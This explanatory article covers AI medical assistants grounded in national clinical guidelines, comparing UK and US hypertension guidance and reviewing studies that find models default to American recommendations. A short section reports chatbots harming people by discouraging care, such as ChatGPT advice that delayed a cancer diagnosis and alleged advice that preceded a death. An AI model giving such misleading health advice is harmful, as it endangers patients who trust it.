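# AI assistants grounded in national clinical guidelines

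## Why clinical guidance differs between countries, and how an assistant is tied to it

AI assistants grounded in national clinical guidelines answer medical questions from one country's published advice on care. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a national body, a professional society or a hospital publishes for clinicians, such as whom to test, when to start a drug and what blood pressure to aim for. The assistant writes its answers using a large language model, which is software that has learned from a very large amount of text to answer questions in prose.

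A general-purpose model answers from its training alone. The training text mixes guidance from many countries, and there is some evidence that the answers lean towards American rules. A doctor in Leeds may therefore get a fluent answer that would be correct in Boston but not in Leeds. Developers try to prevent this by grounding the model, which means choosing the guidance that applies where the user works and making the model answer from it.

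### Who issues guidance in the UK, and what force it has

The main issuer of clinical guidelines in England is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body. Scotland has its own issuer, the Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network (SIGN). SIGN's *Module 1* states that its goal is consistent, evidence-based guidelines for treating people in Scotland. In an interview for MDDUS's *Translating evidence into practice*, SIGN's leaders said that SIGN has the same remit as NICE's guideline arm, and that its parent body, Healthcare Improvement Scotland, handles the rest of what NICE does.

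NICE expects professionals to take its guidelines "fully into account" alongside the patient's needs and preferences, but "it is not mandatory to apply the recommendations", and the clinician remains responsible for the decision. In Scotland, SIGN leaves implementation to each NHS board, the body that runs health services in a region. The pressure to comply is arguably stronger than NICE's wording suggests, because NICE also publishes quality indicators. One of them, *Hypertension*, gives the share of patients aged 80 and over on a hypertension register whose latest blood pressure reading met the guideline's target.

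Technology appraisals have a different legal status. In an appraisal, NICE decides whether the health service should pay for a particular drug, device or other treatment. Under regulation 7 of *The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Constitution and Functions)* (2013), the bodies that buy care for the NHS in England must fund a treatment that NICE recommends, normally within three months. NICE can allow longer if the treatment needs staff, training or facilities that are not yet in place. In Wales, the requirement comes from directions a minister has issued to the NHS, according to NICE's *Implementation*.

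NICE's *Implementing technology appraisal guidance in the NHS* (2018) includes a flowchart of the steps each area then takes. A local committee checks whether the appraisal is relevant, assesses the cost and updates the formulary, the local list of medicines for prescribers. The duty falls on whoever pays, while the patient and her doctor still decide whether she should take the drug. An assistant that reports both guidelines and appraisals as "NICE requires" will mislead users about both.

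Much of what a British doctor looks up in a working day comes from outside NICE. NICE does not own the British National Formulary (BNF), a reference on medicines and their doses, or Clinical Knowledge Summaries (CKS), which give advice for primary care. Hospitals also write local guidance, often on antibiotics or on whom to call at night.

The wording of a recommendation also indicates how strong or certain it is. NICE's *Hypertension in adults* (2019) recommends that clinicians "offer" drugs to adults of any age whose blood pressure is persistently in the higher of two bands (stage 2), but only "consider" them for people over 80 in the lower band whose clinic reading is above 150/90. American cardiology guidelines use numbered classes for the same purpose, from 1 (recommended) down to 3 (no benefit, or harm). An assistant that paraphrases "consider" as "start" changes the advice, even if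 it gets the drug and threshold right.

### Why countries reach different recommendations

Money is the most explicit reason guidance differs between countries. NICE measures the benefit of a new medicine in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine the length of life gained with its quality. Dividing the extra cost by the extra QALYs gives the cost per QALY. A drug that costs £16,000 more than current treatment and adds half a QALY therefore costs £32,000 per QALY, which is within the £25,000 to £35,000 range that NICE now applies. A country with a ceiling of £20,000 per QALY would refuse the drug on the same trial results.

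Clinical trials can't determine where that ceiling should lie. In its consultation on the change, the UK government argued that the threshold should also reflect industrial policy, economic growth and investment, and that these were matters for an elected government. Ministers can now set the figure, though the regulations bar them from dictating the substance of an appraisal. NICE already approves 91% of the roughly 70 medicines or uses it evaluates each year, and it expects the higher range to add three to five approvals a year, which is a small increase.

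Countries also license and sell different medicines. The current American guideline on high blood pressure (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025) lists the pills that combine two or three drugs, using data from the US drug regulator. Of the 14 that pair a diuretic with an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker (ARB), 13 use hydrochlorothiazide as the diuretic. NICE tells British doctors who are starting or changing a diuretic to prefer a newer type such as indapamide. A model that has learned American prescribing habits could easily suggest a combination that a British pharmacist would query.

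Appropriate antibiotic guidance can differ even within a country. A drug that cures most urinary infections in one region may often fail in another because the local bacteria have become resistant to it. The sensible first choice can therefore differ between regions even when doctors have read the same trials, and it can change within a few years. This is a large part of why hospitals write their own antibiotic guidance.

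Guidance also depends on what a health service can deliver. NICE recommends confirming high blood pressure with a device that the patient wears through the day, which requires clinics to have enough of them. According to the International Society of Hypertension's *ISH Hypertension news* (2026), new global guidelines from October 2026 address this by separating "essential" care, which everyone should get, from "optimal" care, which is for places with enough resources.

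Screening policy also varies. The NHS's *High blood pressure* (2024) advises a check for anyone aged 40 or over who has not had one for more than five years, and for younger people who think they might be at risk. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a digest of the 2025 guideline, calls for screening all adults. A healthy 30-year-old asking whether to have a check would get different answers from the two sources.

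### One patient, two targets

An 82-year-old woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure might have a clinic reading of 144/84 millimetres of mercury. The first number is the systolic pressure, when the heart contracts, and the second is the diastolic pressure, between beats.

For people aged 80 and over, NICE sets a clinic target of below 150/90. She meets it, so her reading alone is not a reason for more treatment. Her doctor should still measure her pressure standing up, since a sharp drop on standing raises the risk of a fall. NICE last changed this guideline in February 2026. Its *Update information* lists only an addition on healthy living advice, and the targets did not change.

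In the US the goal is below 130/80 for all adults, though the American Heart Association allows for "additional considerations" in people who need institutional care, have a limited predicted lifespan or are pregnant. If none of these applies, both of her numbers are too high, and a systolic pressure of 140 or more puts her in stage 2 under the American classification. Her doctor would have reason to raise a dose or add a drug. Jones and colleagues base much of their advice on a risk calculator validated only for ages 30 to 79. The full text is somewhat less strict for people of 80 and over, recommending that they start drugs at 130/80 if clinical judgement suggests that the benefits will outweigh the harms and if treatment fits the patient's own goals.

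Much of the disagreement goes back to one American trial, SPRINT, which compared a systolic target of 120 with one of 140. NICE's committee accepted that the lower target somewhat reduced deaths and cardiovascular events, but noted that it also led to more injuries from falls and more acute kidney injury. The committee doubted that the results would apply to Britain. Participants in SPRINT rested alone before an automated device took the reading, which is not common practice in the UK and probably gives lower figures than a British surgery would record. Many participants also had existing heart or kidney disease. These concerns made the committee reluctant to adopt the lower target.

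Jones and colleagues read the same trial more favourably, noting that 12.5% of participants were 80 or older and that the benefit did not differ by age. They pool SPRINT with other trials and judge the harms of a target below 130 to be infrequent, with one extra case of low blood pressure for every 508 people treated.

The two committees, though, worked from different evidence. NICE last reviewed the evidence on targets for people without cardiovascular disease in 2019, while the American committee searched the literature up to June 2024 and could use several later trials. NICE (2019) lists the best target for people over 80 as an open research question. Neither country has good reason to be sure that its own guideline is right here, and the European guidelines, which also differ, do not settle the question. According to *European Hypertension Guidelines*, the European Society of Hypertension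 considers a systolic pressure of 140 to 150 desirable after 80, which would include this patient. The European Society of Cardiology aims for 120 to 129 in most adults, and *The “Lower Is Better” Debate in Hypertension Management* describes the looser limits it permits for frail patients and for those aged 85 and over.

The British answer also depends on facts the question may leave out. If the woman has chronic kidney disease, NICE's target drops to below 140/90, or below 130/80 if she also loses a lot of protein in her urine. She would then be above target in Leeds too.

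The unit for that protein test also differs between countries. British laboratories report the ratio of albumin to creatinine in milligrams per millimole (mg/mmol), while the American guideline uses milligrams per gram (mg/g). Since 1 mg/mmol equals about 8.8 mg/g, NICE's cut-off for the strictest target, 70 mg/mmol, is roughly 620 mg/g. An assistant that mistook an American result of 70 mg/g for 70 mg/mmol would apply the strictest target to a patient whose ratio is about a ninth of the cut-off.

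### Wrong everywhere, or wrong here

Some advice is wrong in both countries, such as an assistant's suggestion that the woman take an ACE inhibitor and an ARB together. NICE rules out this combination for high blood pressure, and so do Jones and colleagues, who cite trials showing a higher risk of kidney damage.

An assistant might suggest replacing table salt with a potassium-based substitute. Jones and colleagues say that such substitutes can be useful, with extra monitoring for people who have kidney disease or take drugs that make the body retain potassium. NICE says they should not be used by older people, pregnant women, people with diabetes or kidney disease, or people on certain blood pressure drugs. For an 82-year-old who has healthy kidneys and takes none of these drugs, the suggestion is reasonable in the US but contrary to national guidance in England.

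An evaluator has to decide which kind of error to count. The salt advice fails on adherence, meaning agreement with a particular guideline's recommendation, but it may well pass if doctors score answers only for whether they are medically defensible. High adherence does not prove that the advice is best for the patient, since the guideline may be behind the evidence.

Advice can also come from the right country's guidance but be out of date. NICE used to suggest a blood pressure target below 130/80 for people with type 2 diabetes and damage to organs such as the eyes or kidneys. It dropped that target in 2019, after its committee found the supporting evidence limited. An assistant that still gives the figure as the general rule is repeating a superseded recommendation, meaning one that its issuer has replaced or withdrawn.

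### Four ways to tie a model to guidance

The simplest way to tie an assistant to a national guideline is to name it in the prompt, for example "answer according to the NICE guideline on hypertension". This may shift the answer towards British practice, but the model still relies on whatever it retained of the guideline from training, which won't include later changes. Before February 2026, for example, recommendation 1.2.11 in the hypertension guideline covered yearly checks for people with type 2 diabetes. NICE then gave that number to the new recommendation on healthy living. A model trained before the change could cite 1.2.11 for the yearly checks without expressing any doubt, and a reader who looked it up would find the recommendation on healthy living instead.

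Web search lets the model fetch current pages before it answers, but search engines rank pages by relevance and popularity and may give little weight to the country of origin. A British user's question about blood pressure can bring up American guidelines, news reports, or an old PDF on a third party's website. Restricting the search to approved sites helps, but it does not guarantee that the model finds the right page or the right paragraph on it.

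Another option is to supply the whole document with the question. The 2023 version of NICE's hypertension guideline is 52 pages long, and a current model can read all of it at once, including tables and footnotes. But somebody still has to choose the document, and one guideline rarely covers everything a patient needs. NICE refers readers to a separate guideline for choosing drugs in kidney disease, and has others for type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, heart failure and people with several conditions at once. Supplying all of them with every question is slow and expensive, and the model may miss the relevant line among hundreds of pages.

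Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual solution to that problem. The developer assembles a guideline corpus, a chosen and versioned collection of texts, and cuts it into passages, or chunks. For each question, the software searches for the best-matching chunks and gives only those to the model, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. The developer controls what is in the corpus and can replace a guideline on the day it changes without retraining the model, and the reader can check the cited passage.

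All of this depends on the search step finding the right chunk. NICE's recommendations 1.4.20 and 1.4.21 are worded almost identically, but the first sets a target of 140/90 for people under 80 and the second sets 150/90 for people of 80 and over. If the software retrieves only 1.4.20, the 82-year-old's doctor may receive an answer that her pressure is too high, with a citation to a real, current NICE recommendation. That answer would be wrong for her, but it would still score well on faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the supplied text supports.

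## A test of whether models favour US guidelines

Testing which country's guidelines a model follows requires cases on which those guidelines disagree. Where American and British guidance match, a correct answer doesn't show which one the model learned. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built at Lille University Hospital in France. It covers neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and spine, where national societies often disagree about whom to scan and how. For a suspected stroke, American protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones favour an early MRI, which helps to identify the cause.

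### Thirty patients with two right answers each

Two neuroradiologists reviewed cases from their hospital to find situations in which an American society and a society elsewhere had issued conflicting recommendations. The recommendations could differ on whether to scan, which kind of scan to use, how soon to scan or which technical settings to use. The neuroradiologists wrote 30 vignettes, or short descriptions of fictitious patients, based on guidelines by 18 societies in the US, France, the UK, Canada and Europe as a whole.

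The researchers gave the vignettes to three general-purpose models: GPT-o3 from OpenAI in the US, Mistral Large from Mistral AI in France, and DeepSeek R1 from DeepSeek in China. They later added MedGemma 1.5, a small Google model specialised in medicine.

In the first condition, the prompt named no guideline. Each of the three main models gave the American answer for 27 of the 30 patients, or 90% (95% confidence interval 74% to 97%). A second run 24 hours later gave consistent results. Translating the vignettes into French changed little, and a French company's model still gave the American answer for 24 of the 30 patients.

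In the second condition, the prompt named the guideline to use, for example the New Orleans Head CT Criteria. Each vignette ran twice, once with the American guideline and once with the conflicting one. The table shows how many answers out of 30 matched the named guideline.

| Model | US answer, none named (English) | US answer, none named (French) | US guideline named | Non-US guideline named | Non-US named, with web search | Non-US named, with PDF |
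|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 27 | 26 | 23 (76.7%) | 11 (36.7%) | 24 (80.0%) | 27 (90.0%) |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 24 | 24 (80.0%) | 9 (30.0%) | 19 (63.3%) | 24 (80.0%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27 | 25 | 26 (86.7%) | 9 (30.0%) | 15 (50.0%) | 26 (86.7%) |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 19 | 18 | 15 (50.0%) | 1 (3.3%) | not tested | not tested |

Naming the guideline in the prompt raised the number of each main model's answers that matched the non-US recommendation from at most three to between nine and eleven, a smaller gain than one might expect. Naming the American guideline did not help. GPT-o3 gave the American answer 27 times when no guideline was named and 23 times when the prompt asked for it, a difference small enough to be chance. One plausible reading is that the models had a habitual answer to each clinical question, usually the American one, and had not retained these guidelines as separate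 documents they could recall by title.

MedGemma did worst. With no guideline named, it never gave the non-US answer in English, and 11 of its 30 answers matched neither guideline. When prompts in French named a guideline, it followed that guideline 16 times if it was American and 5 times if it wasn't. These results don't favour medical specialisation, but MedGemma is also much smaller than DeepSeek. It has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against DeepSeek's 671 billion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of medical training.

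### Web search and the full guideline

Bazerbachi and colleagues then tried two remedies, both with the guideline still named in the prompt. Web search more than doubled the number of correct answers on non-US guidelines for GPT-o3 and Mistral. DeepSeek's correct answers on those guidelines rose from 9 to 15, which Bazerbachi and colleagues do not count as an improvement, and its correct answers on US guidelines fell from 26 to 24.

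Attaching the complete guideline as a PDF worked better. On non-US guidelines, Mistral's correct answers rose from 9 to 24 and DeepSeek's from 9 to 26. On US guidelines, GPT-o3 got all 30 right, and Mistral and DeepSeek got 28 each.

The paper's abstract overstates this result by saying that the full text restored accuracy to above 90% in all models. In the results section, accuracy across US and non-US guidelines combined was 95.0% for GPT-o3, 90.0% for DeepSeek and 86.7% for Mistral, so only GPT-o3 exceeded 90%. No model exceeded 90% on non-US guidelines alone.

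Part of the gain may also come from a change in the set-up. The team ran the baseline through the companies' APIs, the connections that programmers use, but tested the remedies on the public websites to imitate a clinician at work. A public website can add the company's own hidden instructions and may run a different version of the model. The comparison doesn't include a run on the websites with both options switched off, so it can't isolate the effect of the PDF. The move to the website is unlikely to have nearly tripled DeepSeek's score by itself, so the PDF probably does help, but the size of its effect is less certain.

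The researchers also chose the right document every time, and a model given the wrong document might do worse than one given none.

### What the 90% figure measures

The 90% is the share of answers that followed US guidelines in cases the researchers chose because the guidelines conflict, not an error rate. If, hypothetically, guidelines conflicted on one question in ten, a model that followed US guidelines on 90% of those would depart from local guidance for this reason on 9% of all questions. Nobody knows how often guidelines actually conflict, and the rate must vary by specialty. Bazerbachi and colleagues point out that neuroradiology has unusually many guidelines, some of them contradictory, and that the effect might be smaller in fields with more uniform standards.

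The study also does not compare the models with humans. It cites an audit of CT referrals in seven European countries, where adherence to guidelines ranged from 58% to 86%. Doctors evidently depart from guidelines too, although the audit covered ordinary referrals, not cases selected for conflict.

The same two doctors chose the cases and graded the answers. They agreed on 93% of ratings and settled the rest by discussion. That level of agreement suggests they graded consistently, but it would not reveal a bias they shared. The non-US figures pool French, British, Canadian and European guidelines, so they are weak evidence of how the models would handle British guidance in particular.

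The main models in the Lille test were current in spring 2025 and are now several generations old. No one seems to have repeated the test on the leading models of late 2026, but a larger, similar test has used newer models.

### Newer models and other specialties

The larger test draws on BMJ Best Practice, a commercial reference for clinicians that publishes separate American and international editions of some topics. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used a Gemini model to compare 82 pairs of editions and identify the substantive clinical differences. They generated 731 patient scenarios from these differences, each with an American and an international version and a matching set of correct answers.

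One scenario concerns a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and an otherwise low risk of heart disease. The American edition recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for every diabetic patient aged 40 to 75. The international edition here follows NICE, which routinely offers a statin only if the patient's ten-year risk is 10% or more on QRISK3, a British risk calculator. Her risk is 4.5%, so only the American edition would recommend a statin for her.

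The team tested seven of Google's smaller Gemini models and stated the target region in every prompt. The models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the American versions than on the international ones. Supplying the matching edition raised the international score by 18.9 points, to 77.0%, and the American score to 82.4%. These figures imply that, when no edition was supplied, the models followed the international recommendation about 58% of the time and the American one about 69% of the time.

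That gap is much smaller than the 40 to 57 points in Lille's named-guideline condition. Newer models may well be better at this, but the two tests differ too much to show it. The Lille team picked stark conflicts in one specialty, while the Google team collected differences of many sizes across 82 topics. A gap of 5.4 points remained even with the right text supplied, so some of the 11 points may not be bias. The international material may simply be harder to apply.

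The errors are clearer evidence of a lean towards US practice. On international cases, the models sometimes used local terms, such as NHS pathways, a 999 ambulance transfer or Hartmann's solution (an intravenous fluid), but applied thresholds more typical of the US. A British reader would probably find such an answer more convincing than one in American terms, and so be less likely to check it.

Web search added only 4.2 points on international cases, far less than in Lille, most likely because the Lille prompts named the guideline and the model could search for it by title. In the Google test, the model wrote its queries from the patient's description and searched only once, so it could miss the right source or retrieve American ones. Most clinicians' questions are probably closer to those in the Google test.

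The Google test has its own weaknesses. Gemini models extracted the differences, wrote the scenarios, answered them and graded the answers. The grader agreed exactly with physicians on 89% of 200 other plans, but Bergamaschi and colleagues did not validate it on the regional scenarios. The international editions also draw partly on American guidelines, so they are only a rough stand-in for NICE.

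Results on high blood pressure look better, but models could have achieved them with knowledge of American guidelines alone. In *Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models*, Polus, Boczkowski and colleagues (2026) put 40 questions to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in January 2026, telling them to answer strictly from the 2024 European guideline. All three could search the web, and they answered 80% to 82.5% correctly. The researchers did not select questions on which countries disagree.

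Some of the models' mistakes may come from applying American rules. For a 61-year-old woman with diabetes and a blood pressure of 133/69, the European guideline recommends three months of changes to diet and exercise before any drug. Claude recommended starting drugs alongside those changes, and Gemini also favoured treatment. Polus and colleagues attribute such errors to excessive caution, but American guidance also recommends starting drugs at lower pressures in many patients at raised risk. The study compared the answers only with the European text, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

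The pattern is less clear in bowel cancer screening. *Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (Zeng, Steinke and colleagues, 2025) put the same 54 cases to ChatGPT-4.5 from four countries and marked the answers by each country's standards. The model was fully correct in 63.0% of cases in Italy, 55.6% in the UK, 50.0% in Canada and 40.7% in Romania. The study marked Canada's answers against North American guidelines, so Canada should have come first if closeness to American practice decided the score. In the UK, 17 of the 24 imperfect answers were partly correct and 7 were wrong. The study did not check whether the wrong answers matched American guidance, so it shows that accuracy varied by country but not where the errors came from.

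Another small cardiology comparison, *AI-Generated Diet and Exercise Recommendations for Cardiovascular Health* (Nduka, Ndakotsu and colleagues, 2025), used five questions and found that four chatbots' advice on exercise leaned slightly towards American guidelines. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) is broader and measures adherence across nine countries and regions.

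Together, the Lille and Google tests are good evidence that models lean towards American guidance where guidelines conflict. There is little other evidence.

### Health claims authorised in the UK and EU

A model might know British or European rules but not use them unless prompted. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, tested something close to knowledge of those rules. They took 1,975 nutrition and health claims that regulators in Great Britain or the EU have authorised for use on food, a typical one being that calcium is needed for normal bones. They translated the claims into 21 languages and asked seven models whether the evidence supported each one, taking the majority verdict of three runs.

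Average accuracy was about 97% in English and slightly higher in Portuguese, but about 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. It tended to be lower in languages whose grammar is more distant from that of English. The decline was steepest for two of the smaller models, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model and Microsoft's Phi-4.

The high English score is limited evidence of regulatory knowledge, because Garg and Fetzer kept only authorised claims. The correct answer was always "supported", so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. A fairer test would include claims that the regulators rejected. Garg and Fetzer also did not select claims on which American and European regulators differ, so their study can't show whether a model favours one side's rules.

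The same models did much worse on a second set of 9,088 claims, mostly about American public health, with error rates of about 28% to 44%. This set was messier and included false claims that the models had to reject, so the results don't show that they knew European rules better than American ones. For a national health service, the useful finding is that a patient in Britain who asks in Persian may get a less accurate answer than one who asks in English, even about a claim that British regulators have approved.

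### Why the American answer comes first

Bazerbachi and colleagues think unbalanced training text is almost certainly the cause. English made up 93% of the training text for an earlier GPT model, and American sources dominate medical writing in English. Citation habits may add to the imbalance. In a study of 77 lung cancer guidelines, American research received 30.6% of the citations, and no other country reached 15%, even in its own guidelines.

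A share of 30% can produce American answers 90% of the time because models tend to give the most probable answer, so even a modest lead in the training text can lead to the same answer almost every time.

The authors also suspect that human raters, whose scores companies use to adjust a model after its initial training, contribute to the bias towards US guidelines. They argue that many of these raters judge answers by American rules, but the source they cite is a magazine article. They blame European privacy law too, for keeping European medical records out of open datasets. This could explain why models are trained on few European hospital notes, but it is a poor explanation for their lack of information about European guidelines, which contain no patient data.

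None of these studies tested the proposed causes directly, and the companies keep their training text confidential. A proper experiment would train the same model on different mixtures of text, or compare its answers before and after it was trained on the raters' scores. The Lille results are evidence against one explanation, that American companies build in American preferences, because the French and Chinese models behaved the same way.

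The models mostly followed the guideline when it was attached as a PDF, whereas a model with a fixed preference for American rules would have ignored it. Weak recall of foreign guidelines therefore seems a better explanation than a preference for American ones. Bergamaschi and colleagues also saw models readily follow supplied text. When given the wrong country's edition, every model did worse than it had with no text.

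In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) directly tested whether a model guesses the patient's country from the language of the question. Wong described the same patient, with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model recommended the emergency department in 30% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese or Hindi ones, although it rated the symptoms as about equally severe.

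Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the US raised the Japanese rate to 47% and the Hindi rate to 73%. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo cut the rate to 7%. Adding the US location made little difference in English, as one would expect if the model already assumed an American patient. This matters for Britain because a question in English has no obvious sign that it comes from Leeds. Arabic fits the theory less well, because its rate was 30%, the same as for English. The experiment used only one model and one set of symptoms, and no clinician judged which advice was right for each country.

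Wong recommends stating the patient's country in the prompt. This is easy and probably worth doing, but it isn't enough. The Google team stated the region every time and still found the 11-point gap.

The American default also appears outside medicine. *Location Not Found* (2026), a general test of multilingual models, found the default strongest on questions about language, government and infrastructure and weakest on leisure and culture. The models seldom contrasted the local answer openly with the American one (1.4% on average), so a user would rarely get a warning.

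Common testing methods may have helped hide the problem. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) reviewed multilingual medical benchmarks in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* and found that most translate existing questions and treat the original answers as correct in every language. A model that gave a German patient American advice would score full marks on a benchmark translated from American questions.

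### Whether patients have come to harm

There appears to be no documented case of a patient being harmed because a model followed another country's guidance. The documented harms from chatbots have other causes. OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), an entry in an international log of AI incidents, describes a 37-year-old man in Ireland. ChatGPT told him that cancer was an unlikely cause of his sore throat, which would have been bad advice in any country, and he put off seeing a doctor. Months later he learned that he had late-stage cancer of the oesophagus.

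*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports two American lawsuits against OpenAI. In one, a man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. In the other, a family alleges that dangerous advice led to the death of a woman with epilepsy who had tapered off her medication. *AI in Healthcare* (Reiter, 2026) describes 38 cases of harm that researchers found in Danish psychiatric notes, involving problems such as chatbots reinforcing delusions or mania. Foreign guidance was not the central issue in either complaint, as reported, or in the Danish cases.

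This absence is only weak evidence of safety. Harm from the wrong country's guideline would be hard to spot because the advice would look competent and be correct in another country. An unnecessary statin or a CT scan in place of an MRI would seldom lead anyone to search a patient's chat history. An incident report would also have to record which guideline the advice matched, which few people would think to check.

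Foreign advice may also sometimes do no harm, or even help. Bazerbachi and colleagues measured agreement with guidelines, not patient outcomes, and they cite work in Kenya in which an assistant reduced diagnostic errors without strictly following local guidance. Bui and colleagues found no study that tested whether patients do better with uniform answers or with locally adapted ones. In their survey of 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the US, the medical staff were divided on whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language.

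Local fit matters in imaging for practical reasons. A French stroke unit that plans treatment around an early MRI organises its staff, scanners and timings accordingly, and a recommendation for CT could disrupt that sequence even if CT works well elsewhere. A doctor who follows the recommendation may also face a legal risk. Under French malpractice law, as Bazerbachi and colleagues describe it, the standard is what a reasonable clinician working in France would have done, so showing that the scan was standard practice in the US would be little defence.

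## A benchmark of 32,155 recommendations from nine countries and regions

The Lille and Google tests concentrated on points where guidelines conflict, so they don't show how well models follow guidelines across medicine. CPGBench (CPG stands for clinical practice guideline) covers much more of medicine. Andong Tan, Shuyu Dai and colleagues, mainly from Microsoft Research Asia and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describe it in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*.

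### From guideline to conversation

The researchers downloaded 6,115 documents from health departments, medical societies and guideline platforms. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to remove weaker documents such as position papers, and dropped everything published before 2015. That left 3,418 guidelines from the US, Canada, the UK, Germany, Australia, Japan, mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and two international bodies. GPT-4o then extracted 32,155 recommendations from these guidelines.

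NICE is the only British source and supplies 21.7% of the recommendations, or about 7,000. At least one of these comes from a technology appraisal of tebentafusp, a drug for a rare eye cancer, rather than from a guideline in the strict sense.

For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a doctor gives a patient the recommended advice. The prompt included the guideline's country and an instruction to suit the advice to the local health system. Each conversation is used in two tests. In the first, the tested model reads the whole conversation, lists the guideline recommendations in it and names the guidelines they come from. In the second, the conversation stops just before the doctor gives the advice, and the tested model writes the doctor's next turn.

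GPT-4o marks the answers on three measures:

- **Content detection** is the share of conversations in which the model's list includes the recommendation.
- **Title grounding** is the share in which the model names the right guideline.
- **Adherence** is the share in which the model's own reply contains the recommendation or is consistent with it.

Fifty-six clinicians licensed in China checked 1,500 of the conversations and judged 99.86% at least partly suitable for the adherence test. Clinicians and medical students also marked a sample of the models' answers to compare their marks with GPT-4o's.

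### Scores for eight models

The researchers tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025. Baichuan-M2 and Huatuo-o1 are specialised in medicine. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Content detection | Title grounding | Adherence | Adherence, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 29.7 | 63.2 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 13.2 | 50.0 | 48.7 |
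| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1 | 4.8 | 49.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8 | 8.0 | 45.9 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 7.9 | 41.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 4.2 | 37.3 | 32.9 |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3 | 3.6 | 29.5 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4 | 5.3 | 21.8 | 16.7 |

The last column covers 6,632 recommendations, such as giving adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction, where an omission, delay or mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days. A language model picked this subset, with instructions to include unclear cases. Every model adhered to these recommendations less often than to the full set, by 1.3 to 5.1 percentage points. GPT-5's drop of 1.9 points is too small to suggest that it is especially weak in emergencies. The greater concern is that, by this measure, it left out nearly four in ten urgent recommendations.

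Differences between countries are harder to interpret because the mix of topics also varies by region. Preventive medicine, the specialty with the highest adherence, makes up 45% of the World Health Organization's recommendations, while most of Australia's are in internal medicine. A gap between two regions could therefore come from the topics rather than the countries. Every model detected more than half of the recommendations from every region, and the standard deviation between regions was about 3 to 8 points, depending on the model. Adherence was lower than detection in every region.

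### Wrong or missing titles

Even GPT-5 named the right guideline less than 30% of the time, and no model exceeded 60% for any region. Most models did best on titles from the UK, the US and the World Health Organization. GPT-5 beat the DeepSeek and Qwen models on guidelines from most regions, but not on those from mainland China. Four models never named a correct title from the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility, a much smaller body.

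The marking was strict, so models did not necessarily invent the other 70% or more of titles. The instructions to GPT-4o include an example in which a model named the "Colposcopy Quality Improvement Committee national guidelines" and scored zero for leaving out the words "Delivery of Colposcopy Services". Several guidelines can also make the same recommendation, and a model would have failed for naming a real guideline other than the expected one.

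Still, a clinician shouldn't rely on a title that a model generates from memory. Wrong titles are probably the easiest of the failings for a grounded assistant to avoid, because it can copy the title from the document it retrieved.

### Do models know more than they apply?

Tan and colleagues call the difference between detection and adherence a "know-do" gap, meaning that models know the guidelines but often fail to apply them. However, detection is a poor measure of knowledge because the advice is already in the conversation, so a model can find it by reading. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, detected as much as GPT-5 but adhered about a third as often, and it probably knows fewer guidelines. DeepSeek-R1, which came first on detection, had written the conversations. The scoring also didn't penalise models for listing extra recommendations, which favours those that produce long lists.

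The marking also widened the gap. Human markers could give half marks, but GPT-4o could only pass or fail an answer. Among answers that humans gave half marks, GPT-4o passed about 80% of those on detection but only 43% of those on adherence. A rough recalculation from the published proportions puts the gap in this sample at 21 to 24 points on GPT-4o's marks, but at 7 to 10 points when counting only the answers that humans gave full marks. The sample covers just 75 conversations, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that a good part of the gap comes from the marking.

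The researchers report substantial agreement between GPT-4o and the human markers on adherence, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The calculation excludes half marks, which the human markers gave to 44% of the adherence replies.

### What a failed reply means

Human markers judged fewer than a fifth of the sampled adherence replies to be complete misses. Many of the failures in the table are therefore probably partial answers, and some may be sound medical advice.

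A model can fail because it has not reached the recommendation yet. One recommendation in the marking instructions is to screen adults with Down's syndrome for type 2 diabetes every three years from the age of 30, using either of two blood tests. In the example reply, the doctor proposes blood tests and a physical examination and promises to decide the next steps from the results. The reply scores zero because it mentions neither diabetes nor the specific tests, although a real doctor might well order the right test a minute later. A model that first asks about symptoms or other medicines can fail in the same way, even though asking first is often safer.

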